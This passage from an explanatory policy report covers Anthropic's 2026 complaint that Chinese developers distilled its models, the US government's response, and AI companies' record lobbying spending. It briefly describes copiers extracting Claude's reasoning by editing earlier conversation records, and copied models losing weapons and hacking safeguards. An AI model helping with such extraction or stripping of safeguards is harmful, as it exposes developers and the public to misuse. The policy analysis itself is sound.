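DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

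The complaint makes both a security claim and a commercial one. Anthropic argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them to make biological weapons or attack computers. It also objected that competitors were getting its models' abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. The abilities it listed are mostly ones customers pay for. The security claim has some basis, since coding skill can help with hacking, but Anthropic did not report that anyone had extracted instructions for making weapons.

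Anthropic then used the complaint to argue for chip controls. It said that much of China's progress, which some people had taken as a sign that the controls were failing, was copied, and that copying on such a scale itself takes advanced chips. On this view, good Chinese models are a reason to tighten the controls rather than abandon them. That may be right, but it needs evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Without that evidence, any Chinese success could count in the controls' favour. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions on the copiers, concedes that the public record doesn't show how important distillation is to any particular developer. It also notes that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies being copied.

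A person familiar with Z.AI's plans has since told The Business Times that the Chinese developer's flagship model was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This suggests that Z.AI relied significantly on distillation, although it wasn't among the three developers Anthropic had accused. The source was anonymous, and staff might prefer to blame American safeguards for a delay that had other causes. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month.

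### What officials did about distillation

The House Foreign Affairs Committee reacted within two months. On 22 April it approved a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify companies that copy American models. The government would publish their names, and a committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List. The President could also choose to freeze their assets.

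The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the foreign groups accountable.

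Anthropic had written of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February. In the memo, as quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios also repeated the company's two-part argument that copiers could sell seemingly comparable products at a fraction of the cost and could strip out security protections. He added the administration's own worry that copiers could undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

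The memo named no companies, but on 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused. This is some of the best evidence that a developer's public complaint affected the Trump administration's actions. Anthropic had also said it was giving the authorities technical details, so officials didn't have to rely on its blog post alone.

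The idea wasn't new to officials, however. Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, had said in 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026), so he already agreed with American developers about distillation. The complaints probably gave officials names, numbers and a reason to act that spring, but few officials needed persuading.

No known export control followed from the companies' complaints. An interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, before Anthropic's complaint. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, officials still hadn't published the listing in June 2026 because they wanted to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Listings for more than 100 other companies were also on hold. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the list over distillation,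 according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Officials also left out the part of Anthropic's argument about chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, urged the White House to supplement Kratsios's memo with measures on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic again cited distillation in July when it called for tighter export controls.

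Meanwhile, the developers did much to protect their models themselves. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of earlier conversation with Claude, a method copiers had used to extract its reasoning. If Z.AI's delay is a guide, such defences held back Chinese competitors before the November chip rule existed. Developers also want to exchange more information about copiers, but they hesitate because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. An antitrust exemption could help them stop fraud, but it would also let the largest American developers cooperate more closely, so the limits of the exemption would matter.

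### What lobbying figures can and can't show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. The figures below come from Infobae and Quartz (2026), and the topics from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Some topics in the latest filing |
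|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $1.4 million | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing, 6G |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | Export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, children's online safety, data centres' electricity costs |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, copyright, antitrust |

Larger technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs do. Meta spent $5.9 million in the latest quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Apple spent $3.1 million, and Google regularly spends over $3 million.

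Nvidia's and Anthropic's lobbying totals may not be as close as they look, because Nvidia calculates its spending under tax rules while Anthropic and OpenAI use the definition in the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the three companies' combined total at about $7.5 million, more than the $5.79 million in the table. Infobae attributes the gap to the difference in accounting methods.

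Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI have raised more than $100 million, over 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying from April to June. But the super PACs' combined total doesn't show whether the money helped supporters or opponents of chip controls.

Lobbying totals have the same weakness. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a topic in a filing doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes a given measure. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls but wanted opposite things. The totals also don't show how much a company spent on each topic. Anthropic may have spent most of its $2.11 million lobbying on chips, or on children's safety and electricity bills.

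People who study the industry disagree about what the money is for. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI said that all of it supports no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. That is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees an effort both to deter regulation and to win government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Steinhauser's description doesn't fit Anthropic's support for chip controls, and Sacks's doesn't fit Nvidia at all.

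The sums spent on lobbying are also small compared with what is at stake. Anthropic's federal lobbying for the first nine months of 2026 cost about $5.6 million, roughly an eighth of the yearly saving in the example of the 10,000 rented chips. Direct access to officials can cost even less. Huang's meetings with Trump in 2025 probably did more for Nvidia's sales to China than most of its registered lobbying, and lobbying totals don't measure what such meetings achieve.
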